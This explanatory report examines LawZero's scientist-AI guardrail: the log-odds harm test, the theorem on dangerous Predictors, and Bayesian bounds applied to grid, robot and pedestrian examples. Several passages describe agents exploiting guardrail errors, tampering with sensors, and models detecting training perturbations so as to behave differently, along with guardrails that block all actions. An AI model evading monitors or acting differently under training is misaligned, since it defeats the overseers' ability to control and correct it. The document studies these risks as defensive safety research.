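The ministry asks whether the clinics would cause deaths. Before the ministry receives an answer, the guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate whether releasing that answer would make harm more likely than withholding it.

People have to choose the harmful event, H, but they can describe it in ordinary language, here perhaps as "more than 1,000 children in the region die of measles within a year". Bengio sees this as the main advantage over approaches that need a formal specification, and told 80,000 Hours that it is "essentially impossible" to write a formula for harm in domains that involve people and society. If the description is ambiguous, for example about whether to count children who die of pneumonia after catching measles, the Predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings, and a reading that makes harm likely will raise the estimate. Choosing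 the right H is still a hard problem, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They remark that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

The guardrail compares log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

increase = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if it is withheld

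A negative result counts as zero. If the increase is at least t, the guardrail threshold, the system withholds the answer.

Suppose the ministry will keep the mobile teams if it gets no answer, and is equally likely to go ahead with the plan or drop it if it hears "7%". (How forecasts change what people do is a separate problem, discussed later.) The probability of H is then 1% if the system withholds the answer and 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 1% = 4% if it releases it. Releasing the answer raises the odds from about 0.010 to 0.042, a factor of about 4.1. The natural logarithm of 4.1 is 1.4, so the system withholds the answer if t = 1 and releases it if t = 2.

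Suppose instead that the ministry has already decided to open the clinics and only a warning could stop it. Withholding the answer leaves the risk at 7%, while releasing it lowers the risk to 4%. Because releasing the answer doesn't raise the risk, the guardrail counts the increase as zero and releases it. The answer and the facts about measles are the same in both cases, but the guardrail's decision depends on what the ministry would do without the answer.

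A limit on the increase in log-odds is also stricter for small risks. Going from one in a million to four in a million raises the log-odds by 1.4, the same as going from 1% to 4%. Going from 50% to 60% raises them by only 0.4, so an answer that did this would pass at t = 1, although it would add far more expected deaths. A ministry that cares about the number of deaths may also want to limit the absolute risk.

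### Why withholding must be the safe option

The guardrail counts only the harm that an answer adds compared with not answering. A system that withheld every answer would get a perfect score, even if children died for lack of an answer. Bengio and colleagues accept this and restrict their analysis to situations where withholding is the cautious choice and leads to no action.

That holds for the vaccine question as long as the mobile teams keep working. If their funding runs out in June, withholding the forecast may mean no vaccination at all. Good estimates would show that withholding is then a high risk. But Bengio and colleagues also recommend withholding when the Predictor's estimates are unreliable, and in that case the ministry would get no forecast when it most needed one. The guardrail also misses harms outside H. For example, the clinics might free nurses to treat malaria, but a guardrail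 that covers only measles deaths would not count the malaria patients who die while the ministry waits.

Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding is risky. If the guardrail checks actions rather than answers, someone also has to supply a cautious default action. The grid had one in its backup controller. For a vaccination programme, people would have to work out a default for each decision, and they might disagree about which option is the cautious one.

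### The theorem on dangerous Predictors

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated the harm of certain plans could cause the guardrail to approve a harmful one. The central theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. This theorem is separate from the bound on harm that Bengio proposed in 2024.

The theorem starts from a harmful event H and a limit on the total increase in its log-odds, over everything the system does with its guardrail in place. A Predictor is dangerous if it exceeds that limit according to the exact posterior. Then, at every step of training:

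probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes the Predictors that are possible before training, when the network's settings are random. If we sort these Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall. Some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction of any band.

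Training multiplies the dangerous fraction of each band by at most C_bad, so the fraction afterward is at most C_bad × R_shell. If this limit holds for every band, it also holds for the average over whichever bands training ends up in. With R_shell at one in a billion and C_bad at 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

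The argument therefore depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because the harms they have in mind take many coordinated errors, and most ways of being wrong don't serve any particular plan. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to many healthy users, the chatbot would have to make each of them gradually more vulnerable, and the guardrail would have to misjudge its replies repeatedly. With 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

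The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues call the 1 in 100 illustrative. A single mistaken assumption in the Predictor, such as that agreeing with a distressed person always helps, could cause all 10,000 errors. The relevant fraction would then be closer to 1 in 100 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with many other things the Predictor must get right to have a low loss. They also require training to give questions about harm enough weight that errors on them significantly increase the loss. They concede in an appendix that the argument can fail if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

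The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence invariance. Training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that training does respond to, such as being easy to reach from a random start. The theorem assumes that this accidental favouring is limited. The wider argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the posterior towards harm.

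Neither factor can be computed directly. Deciding whether even one Predictor is dangerous requires the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate. Measuring R_shell would also require examining random networks with a low loss, which almost never occur. C_bad compares the same fractions before and after training, so measuring it has both problems and would also require many full training runs. Testers can search for dangerous Predictors among those with a similar loss. Finding many would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

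Anyone could check the grid controller's barrier function by putting in numbers. The 2026 theorem identifies two quantities that need to be small, but people have to judge from general arguments whether they are.

### What the theorem leaves out

Unlike in the chatbot case, a single answer to the vaccine question may be enough to cause harm. If the Predictor puts the risk from the clinics at 1.5% when the evidence supports 7%, the guardrail releases the answer and the ministry disbands the mobile teams. No coordination is needed for this to happen. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that one mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, because those harms require many errors or very large ones. Their argument therefore doesn't cover many of the decisions that a ministry would want help with.

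Several other things are outside the theorem's scope, and each could affect the vaccine question:

- **Honest mistakes.** The Predictor may be wrong because it had too little data or too little computing power.
- **Hazards that the data don't reveal.** The theorem measures danger against the posterior rather than against what really happens. If no record hints that floods will cut off the clinics, the exact posterior may put the risk at 2%, and a Predictor that also answers 2% doesn't count as dangerous.
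- **Misuse.** A government could ask which districts depend most on the mobile teams, and withdraw them from the ones that voted for the opposition.
- **Adversarial queries.** Someone who wants the clinics to open could look for a wording that gets a low estimate of harm. Rewriting the sources helps a little, since a hidden instruction in a document becomes a record that somebody wrote it. Bengio and colleagues leave the full problem to future work.

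All four matter less in a bounded domain like the grid, where a battery controller doesn't take questions from the public. On an open-world question, the evidence normally has gaps and people with an interest in the answer write many of the sources, so the mistakes that the theorem does not cover are the ones to expect most often.

More computing power would help with only some of them. It brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, but better evidence is needed to bring the posterior closer to the truth. The design also assumes that the causes of future events were already at work in the past data, which is reasonable for the measles virus but less certain for a country's first attempt to vaccinate every village from fixed clinics.

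### When acceptable answers add up

Even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, harm could build up over many answers that each pass the guardrail, because the guardrail checks each answer against t separately.

Suppose the ministry asks about 50 districts one at a time, and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.1. With t = 1, every answer passes easily. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the probability of H from 1% to 60%. The combined increase could also be larger than the sum. For example, closing the teams in any one of the 50 districts might be safe only as long as the neighbouring districts keep theirs.

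Bengio and colleagues therefore require the whole sequence of answers to stay within the limit on total harm under the exact posterior. They note that this doesn't follow from the check on single answers, and that people have to verify or assume it for each use of the system. For a fixed number of answers, they suggest dividing the limit among them or keeping a running total. If the limit were 1, an equal division would give each district 0.02, and the system would withhold all 50 answers. With a running total, the system would release the first ten answers and then stop, so which districts got a forecast would depend on the order of the questions.

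Neither method works well for a service that answers a million questions, because each answer's share would be 0.000001, far smaller than any likely error in the estimates. The guardrail can also use earlier questions, which would help it detect that the neighbouring districts have already lost their teams. The design makes this optional and leaves the details to future work.

### Objections and replies

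In an 80,000 Hours interview before the paper came out, Rob Wiblin raised the old criticism that anyone can turn a question-answering system into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio agrees, and LawZero plans to do this, with a second question about harm. He sees no contradiction, because the goals would be explicit and open to inspection instead of hidden in the network. However, the 2026 proofs cover only the Predictor, not the agents that people might build on it.

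The problem is harder when the guardrail monitors an agent that someone else has trained. A capable agent could learn where the guardrail's estimates are wrong and exploit those errors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless", since every neural network makes some mistakes. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit cases where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. But LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail for other companies' agents, whose training it won't control. For those agents, Bengio relies on the guardrail to detect when its own estimates are unreliable and reject the actions concerned. He presents this as a way to gain time, not a full answer. The additional controls that *AI Safety* recommends would at least force the agent to get past several partly independent checks.

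Wiblin also asked whether a system that learns what "true" means from mathematics, computer code and scientific data could apply it to politics or psychology, where almost every record is a communication act. He could imagine either outcome. Bengio replied that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. On the vaccine question, that would make the system useless but not harmful, if withholding an answer is safe. The 2026 paper is less reassuring, because it acknowledges that a Predictor with finite training can be overconfident on rare questions. It treats the wider claim as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when someone rephrases or translates a statement.

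A further objection is that a neural network may contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues think their design solves part of this problem, because the Explainer has to put hidden causes into words and training penalises explanations that don't fit together. The design still can't extract anything the network represents but can't put into words. Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden goals of this kind would still have to produce the coordinated errors that the theorem covers, so their reply is only as strong as the case for a small R_shell.

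The last objections concern ability and cost. A system that never acts can't run experiments, and Wiblin suspected that if scientist AI reasoned better than current models, the leading companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that a good Predictor can estimate which experiment would teach people the most, and people or a supervised agent can then run it. He expects scientist AI to be more capable than a language model of the same size because it learns causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. He said the companies are too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different method. His predictions about ability can't be settled until such a system is trained. He agreed that using a Predictor as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double computing costs, though a specialised guardrail might need less computing.

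### Experiments up to December 2026

LawZero has planned two kinds of experiment. In the first, it would train small models from scratch with the new loss and the rewritten data, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the second, it would take a larger existing model, continue training it with the new method, and measure whether deception declines during this training. The second is cheaper and would produce a more capable system, but the theorem requires training from scratch, so it wouldn't apply.

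Bengio told 80,000 Hours of an early finding that when LawZero gave openly available models a little extra training on anything at all, most of them did worse on standard tests. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it harder to show that the new method preserves a model's abilities, since scores may fall for reasons unrelated to the method.

In November 2026, LawZero's list of research included one experimental paper, which tested existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence in a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, easily identified the sentence, often without any mistakes. One disturbance imitated dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A model that can detect dropout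 might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently. The result supports LawZero's worries about current models, but it is not evidence about how well a Predictor would work.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described scientist AI as still under construction in November 2026, and LawZero said in early December that it was developing the system. By then, Canada and Germany had committed up to $300 million to the work. Bengio thinks that hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

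## Using a learned posterior inside a verifier

The grid controller's certificate assumed that the generators store 50 gigajoules of energy. On a real grid, engineers have to estimate that figure. A learned posterior could show which values are still plausible, and a verifier could check the controller against all of them.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived rules for using a learned posterior inside a verifier, with any list of theories. The paper is the most explicit link between scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI. The world model is a posterior over theories, and the safety specification is a limit C on the probability of a harmful event H. The verifier calculates an upper bound on that probability for each action an AI system proposes, and the guardrail blocks the action if the bound is above C. The data must contain some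 information about what is harmful, and the paper leaves open how to collect it.

### Three theories about a grid

Suppose a grid operator wants to lend half its batteries to electricity traders for an hour. The harmful event is that the frequency falls below 49.2 hertz during that hour. Engineers have three theories about how much energy the generators store, and they have already updated the weights using past disturbances. All the numbers are invented:

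| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GJ | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 40 GJ | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 30 GJ | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The weighted average is:

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0077

A guardrail that used this average with C at 5% would allow the loan. But if the generators store 30 GJ, the risk is 30%, about 39 times the average.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the theories is like taking a weighted vote, which the right member can lose. Always using the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but one far-fetched theory could then block everything. The 2024 paper instead uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The paper defines "plausible" differently in each of its two main results.

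### When the observations are independent

Proposition 3.3 multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product. That theory's probability of harm is the bound. In symbols, let τ* be the true theory, D the data, and x the action and its circumstances. After enough observations:

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D), where τ̃ maximises P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D)

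In the example, the products are 0.0009 for 50 GJ, 0.0008 for 40 GJ and 0.006 for 30 GJ. The bound is therefore 0.30, and the guardrail blocks the loan.

The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the true theory, τ*, is on the list with a prior above zero. The posterior weight of τ* then approaches 1 as data accumulate, and the bound holds once τ* outweighs every other theory. If τ̃ is a different theory, it has a smaller weight than τ*, but its weight multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

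Nobody can tell when "enough observations" have come in, because that depends on which theory is true. Suppose an unlucky run of early data lowers the weight of the 30 GJ theory to 0.002 and raises that of the 40 GJ theory to 0.098. The 40 GJ theory now has the largest product, and the bound drops to 0.01. If the 30 GJ theory is true, the bound is too low by a factor of 30.

Independent data are also rare in control problems. The controller's actions affect its later measurements, and the grid changes as old power stations close.

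### When each observation depends on the last

Proposition 4.5 drops the assumption of independence. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories:

keep τ if P(τ | D) ≥ α × (weight of τ + weight of all likelier theories)

The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept:

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max P(H | x, τ, D) over the kept theories τ

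| Theory | Weight | Weight including likelier theories | Fraction | Kept at α = 0.05 | Kept at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GJ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 GJ | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 GJ | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| **Bound on harm** | | | | **0.01** | **0.30** |

The choice of α therefore decides whether the operator may lend the batteries. To get a guarantee, the operator has to choose α so that:

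α < δ × P(τ*)

Here P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory, and δ is the chance of failure the operator will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time. The operator doesn't need a new δ for each question, which helps when a controller makes thousands of decisions a day.

The proof uses a supermartingale, the same tool used to certify controllers under random disturbances. Here the supermartingale is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. Because the true theory generates the data, the data tend to support it on average, and this quantity never rises in expectation. If the three grid theories start with equal priors of 1/3, the quantity starts at 3, so the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%. At 60, the weight of the true theory would be 1/60, or about 0.017. If α is below that, the probability that the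 rule never discards the true theory is at least 95%.

The same arithmetic gives the confidence behind each bound in the table. The rule keeps the true theory with a probability of at least 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85% at α = 0.05, and at least 97% at α = 0.01. The more reassuring bound of 0.01 therefore has a much weaker guarantee than the bound of 0.30.

### What a longer list of theories costs

The condition on α becomes stricter as the list grows. The 2024 paper doesn't include the following figures, but they follow from its condition.

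Suppose engineers start with 1,000 equally likely grid models. If δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The guardrail then has to include a model in its checks until the model's weight falls below about one in 20,000.

That is manageable if the data distinguish between the models. If each disturbance on the grid is twice as likely under the true model as under a rival, 15 disturbances make the true model more than 20,000 times as likely as that rival.

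For an open-world question, the list has to include far more theories. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit in a theory's description. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or about 125 characters of plain text, then has a prior of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ at 0.05, α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³.

More data can make up for part of this. About 1,005 observations that each favor the true theory two to one would rule out a rival with the same prior, which isn't an unreasonable number. But no amount of past data can rule out a rival that agrees with the true theory about everything so far and differs only about the proposed action. One such rival is the true theory with "but this action will cause a disaster" added. If the addition takes 50 bits, the rival has 2⁻⁵⁰ of the true theory's weight, or about one part in 10¹⁵. With α below 10⁻³⁰², the rule has to keep it. The bound is then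 correct but useless, because a rival like this can be written for any action, which makes the bound 100% for all of them.

The 1,000 grid models avoid this problem because engineers wrote the list. All the models share the same physics and differ only in a few numbers, so none contains an arbitrary exception for tomorrow. The first open problem in the 2024 paper is how to limit this kind of overcaution. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help, but they don't prove a limit.

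### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the two rules in a simulated "bandit" problem, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms had a known subset of ten features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of paying features it had, and each reward varied around that average.

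If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the expected reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this to imitate cases in which profit conflicts with safety.

The agent favoured arms that it expected to pay well, and it updated its posterior after every reward. A guardrail removed any arm whose estimated chance of explosion was above C. If it removed all ten, the episode ended without an explosion. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, with four guardrails:

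| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory's probability | Almost no deaths when C was low, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The weighted average over theories | No deaths when C was low. At higher C, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with cheating |
| Proposition 3.3 | The theory with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
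| Proposition 4.5 | The most pessimistic theory kept | With α near 0, few deaths and little reward. With α near 1, frequent deaths |

Even perfect knowledge doesn't help if the risk limit is too loose. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93), which is why the cheating guardrail did badly at C = 0.1.

The rule from Proposition 4.5 is more elaborate than the simple average, but with middling values of α it did only about as well, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The hidden list could take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, and any guarantee at all would need α below about 0.001. These values are at the cautious end of the scale, where the guardrail rejected almost every arm.

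A separate test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true risk. It was high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of safe arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. Evaluations of such a guardrail should therefore check dangerous actions separately, because a good overall score can hide failures on them.

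The experiment was also easy in that the true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, so the results don't show what happens when every candidate is wrong.

### From the theorem to a guardrail

A scientist AI would have to apply these rules to a neural network's approximation of the posterior, and small errors in that approximation can greatly change the bound. Suppose the network gives 30 GJ a weight of 0.009 instead of the correct 0.02. At α = 0.01, the rule drops that theory, and the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.01. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for such errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

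Finding the most pessimistic theory is a further problem. Drawing theories at random from the posterior is a poor way to search, because a theory with a weight of 0.0001 turns up on average only once in 10,000 draws. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to look for cautious theories. This search would improve with more computing power but might still miss a relevant theory at any given moment. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers, it is probably at level 6, which covers probabilistic inference that becomes exact only in the limit.

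The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 is simpler. It adds a safety margin for approximation error to the Predictor's estimate, which should match the posterior average. In the grid example, a margin of 0.005 would raise the estimate from 0.0077 to 0.0127. This covers small errors in the Predictor's calculation of the average, but it does not protect the operator if the 30 GJ theory is true, because the gap between 0.0077 and 0.30 comes from the averaging.

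Unlike an average, the 2024 rule can also help prevent sensor tampering. Suppose the grid's only evidence of harm is a frequency meter. The theories "harm means a low frequency" and "harm means a low reading on the meter" make the same predictions as long as the meter works, so the data can't separate them. An agent could avoid harm under the "low reading" theory by tampering with the meter. If α is small enough, the rule in Proposition 4.5 very probably keeps both theories until the meter first fails. If the "low frequency" theory also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

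### Estimating a controller's parameters

These problems are much smaller when the theories differ only in a few physical quantities. The grid certificate can then absorb the uncertainty directly. If the generators store E gigajoules, the frequency falls at a rate inversely proportional to E, and the barrier function becomes:

B = f − 49.2 − (50 / E) × (0.5 − p)²

As before, f is the frequency and p is the power from the batteries in gigawatts. A certificate for 30 GJ also covers 40 and 50 GJ, because the frequency falls more slowly when the generators store more energy. An engineer therefore only needs the lowest value of E that the α rule keeps. If the batteries are idle, the backup controller has to take over at these frequencies:

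| Lowest E kept | Backup takes over at |
|---|---|
| 50 GJ | 49.45 Hz |
| 40 GJ | 49.51 Hz |
| 30 GJ | 49.62 Hz |

Being cautious about the 30 GJ theory gives the operator 0.17 hertz less freedom, which is far better than blocking every action. The certificate is still an ordinary proof, and only the claim that E is at least 30 GJ depends on the posterior.

Engineers need such estimates. *DAE-Aware Bayesian Inference for Joint Generator-Network Parameter Estimation* (Albustami, Taha and Mahadevan, 2026) points out that the properties of old generators drift from the manufacturer's specifications over decades of use and repair. The electronics that connect solar panels and batteries can imitate inertia, but the amount isn't printed on a nameplate. Sensors on the grid measure voltage and frequency at least 30 times a second, and engineers can infer something about these hidden quantities from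 the grid's response to a disturbance.

Albustami and colleagues' method calculates a posterior for the generators and the network together. On a standard test network with three generators, it accurately estimated 21 unknowns: the inertia and damping of each generator, plus 15 electrical properties of the network. It also did well in a short study of a larger network, with 39 connection points instead of nine. They call the work a proof of concept and don't attempt to scale it up to a real grid.

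Even on the small network, many combinations of the 21 values produced almost the same response. This is a mild version of the problem with open-ended lists. If engineers assume the wrong values for the power lines, the estimates for the generators shift to compensate. The model can fit all the past data but fail when someone switches a line off. A verifier should therefore check the controller against the whole range of combinations that fit the data, and under different arrangements of the network.

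There are alternatives to a posterior. *A Practical Approach Towards Inertia Estimation Using Ambient Synchrophasor Data* (2025) estimates each generator's inertia from routine measurements, assuming only that errors in the measurements and network data stay within limits. This method may suit a verifier that also works with hard limits.

### From a posterior to a certificate

Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, produced a certificate from raw data. They tested their method on a standard model of a nerve cell with two state variables. They gave the program the form of the equations, but not three of their parameters, and 2,000 noisy measurements of only one of the variables.

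The method has three steps:

1. Draw 928 sets of values for the unknown numbers from the posterior.
2. Use 696 of them to find a single barrier function that works for every one.
3. Test that function on the other 232.

If more than 5% of the plausible systems violated the certificate, 232 random draws would almost certainly include one of them. A certificate that passes the test therefore holds for the true system with at least 95% probability, at 99.9% confidence. The program found a candidate certificate in all 50 simulated runs. Of these, 36 passed the test, and all 36 also held for the true system.

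This guarantee relies on the posterior more heavily than Proposition 4.5 does. Lefringhausen and colleagues assume that the true values are a random draw from the prior, whereas the α rule only requires a known lower bound on the true theory's prior probability. In their experiment, the true values lay almost exactly at the centre of the prior, which made it an easier test than one with a prior centred on the wrong values.

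### Faults and wear

Fault rates suit the combination well, because engineers can count faults. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, update the rate of a recurring fault with a simple formula:

new estimate = (n + t₀ × λ₀) / (t + t₀)

Here n is the number of faults in an observation time t, λ₀ is the initial estimate of the rate, and t₀ is the observation time that the initial estimate counts for. Experts seldom agree on λ₀ and t₀, so the method accepts a range for each. Suppose engineers expect a battery unit to fail between 0.01 and 0.02 times a month, and give that estimate the weight of 50 to 100 months of observation. If they then see three faults in 100 months, the new estimate is between 0.020 and 0.027 faults a month. A verifier can check the system against that whole range.

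Some faults are so serious that engineers hope never to observe one, and without observations the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask experts for only a few statements, such as that they are 88% sure the rate of catastrophic damage is below a certain level. The method then finds the lowest and highest estimates that any prior fitting those statements could produce.

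This method was tested on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the anchor chains of floating wind turbines. The robot's plan had to keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and stay within the remaining battery energy. At one chain, all eight possible plans met both limits at first. After one failed cleaning attempt, the verifier accepted seven, and after a second, only five. The robot followed one of those five and succeeded on the third attempt.

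A learned posterior could account for battery wear in a similar way. The grid certificate also assumed that the batteries could supply 500 megawatts, but batteries lose capacity with age. Charging records could give a posterior for the remaining capacity, and the verifier could use a low value from it. In all these cases the physics is known, only a few numbers are uncertain, and regular measurements narrow them down. The approach would work less well for a sudden change, such as an attack on the batteries' software, because earlier records would contain little evidence of it.

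None of these tasks requires a general Predictor, one that can answer questions about the whole world. A specialised statistical model is cheaper and easier to check. A general Predictor might help with the parts that experts now supply by hand. For example, it could read maintenance reports, then suggest ranges for λ₀ and identify faults that the engineers have left out. If it suggested a bad range for a common fault, measurements would gradually correct it, but they would not correct the range for a fault that never occurs in the records.

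### Working systems by December 2026

Nobody appears to have published a working system that puts a scientist AI Predictor inside a verifier. LawZero was still developing the Predictor, ARIA had cancelled the second phase of its physical applications, and the combination that *AI Safety* recommends is only a proposal.

ARIA is still funding theory that could help. It wants a common mathematical language for both probabilistic models and set-valued models, which only list what is possible. Specifications in that language could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, similar to the test in LawZero's guardrail.

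Learned guardrails for AI agents exist, but they work differently. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one built by training a world model on records of what agents did, then training that model to score how dangerous the next step is and how risky the whole sequence of steps has become. The scores come from a single trained network, so the guardrail has no list of theories from which to take the most pessimistic. The closest things to a working combination are the nerve-cell certificates and the underwater robot, both of which use small, specialised posteriors and have run only in simulation.

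## Why people are hard to model for both approaches

Engineers can describe an old generator with known equations and a few uncertain numbers, but nobody has equations like that for a person. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and simple enough for people to inspect. They add that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. A safety proof that relied on it would require trusting one very powerful AI to check another.

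One proposal is to use a model that doesn't try to predict people so closely. A set-valued model lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system stays safe in every case. The model can then be very simple. For a pedestrian, a limit on walking speed may be enough.

### Braking for everyone near the lane

A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 0.5 + 10/6 ≈ 2.2 seconds, having covered about 13 metres. If the model's only constraint on a pedestrian is that she walks at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, she can cover about 4.3 metres in that time. If the verifier requires that nobody can reach the lane ahead of the car before it has stopped, the car has to brake for anyone within 4.3 metres of that stretch of lane.

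Most pavements are closer to the road than that. At a speed of v metres per second, the distance in metres is:

2 × (0.5 + v/6) = 1 + v/3

If someone is standing 2 metres from the lane, the car can drive at most 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h. If the person is 1 metre away, it can't move at all, because they could step in front of it before the brakes respond. The rule is stricter than necessary, since the car would pass some of these people before they reached the lane. But a more exact rule wouldn't help much on a street where people stand at the kerb.

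In a dense crowd, a robot may stop because it finds no movement that it considers safe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to train a robot that takes account of how people and robots make way for each other. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicted where pedestrians were heading, marked out the area in which the robot would probably freeze or get in people's way, and steered the robot around it. In difficult scenes, the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods. Both methods get the robot moving by assuming more about people than a limit on their speed, and neither comes with a proof that the assumptions hold.

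Another way is to start with the full set of possible movements and shrink it for people who behave predictably. Suppose the car's software compares two descriptions of a pedestrian. In the first, she walks along the pavement and drifts sideways at no more than 0.3 metres per second. In the second, she might go anywhere at up to 2 metres per second. If each half-second of walking straight ahead is three times as likely under the first description, five such observations move the odds from even to 3⁵ = 243 to 1 in its favour. If the car then relies on the first description, it only has to brake when she is within about 0.65 metres of the lane. If she turns towards the road, the software goes back to the full set.

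That makes the car usable but weakens the guarantee. A child may walk straight ahead until she sees a friend across the road. If she is 1 metre from the lane, she can be in it half a second later, by which time it is too late to go back to the full set. Small error rates also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the smaller set is wrong for one pedestrian in 100,000 and the car passes 500 a day, the chance that it is right about every pedestrian for a year is about 16%.

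People may also change their behaviour because of the car. Once pedestrians learn that driverless cars always brake for them, some will step out more readily. This doesn't affect the full set, which assumed nothing about their habits, but it makes a smaller set based on their past behaviour less reliable.

### Inferring what people intend

Scientist AI would try to make the predictions that a set-valued model avoids. Suppose the health ministry asks parents whether they will take their children to the new fixed clinics. Scientist AI records each reply as something a parent said, and its Predictor would treat the reply as evidence about its hidden cause, which is whether the parent intends to go.

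Suppose 60% of parents intend to go. Of these, 95% say yes when asked, and so do 60% of the others, out of politeness. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" raises the probability that a parent intends to go from 60% to 70%. If the parent also asks about bus times, which 50% of those who intend to go and 10% of the others do, the probability rises to 92%.

The ministry can later count how many parents came, but not how many intended to. One parent may have missed the bus, and another may have come only because a neighbour was driving. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that in general we can only infer how probable they are. The figure of 92% is still right or wrong in one sense, because it either follows from the prior and the evidence or it doesn't. But if the ministry has misjudged how many parents say yes out of politeness, the answer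 will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

This matters most when the ministry changes something. The attendance figures are the same whether the parents who stayed away had intended to come but had no transport or had never intended to come, but a free bus would bring them in only if transport was the problem.

The inference assumes, among other things, that some theory the Predictor can express is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that words, mathematics and code together can express every known scientific model. But an accurate theory of how parents decide might be extremely long, and the prior gives shorter theories more weight, so the Predictor could need a great deal of data before the correct theory became more probable than its rivals.

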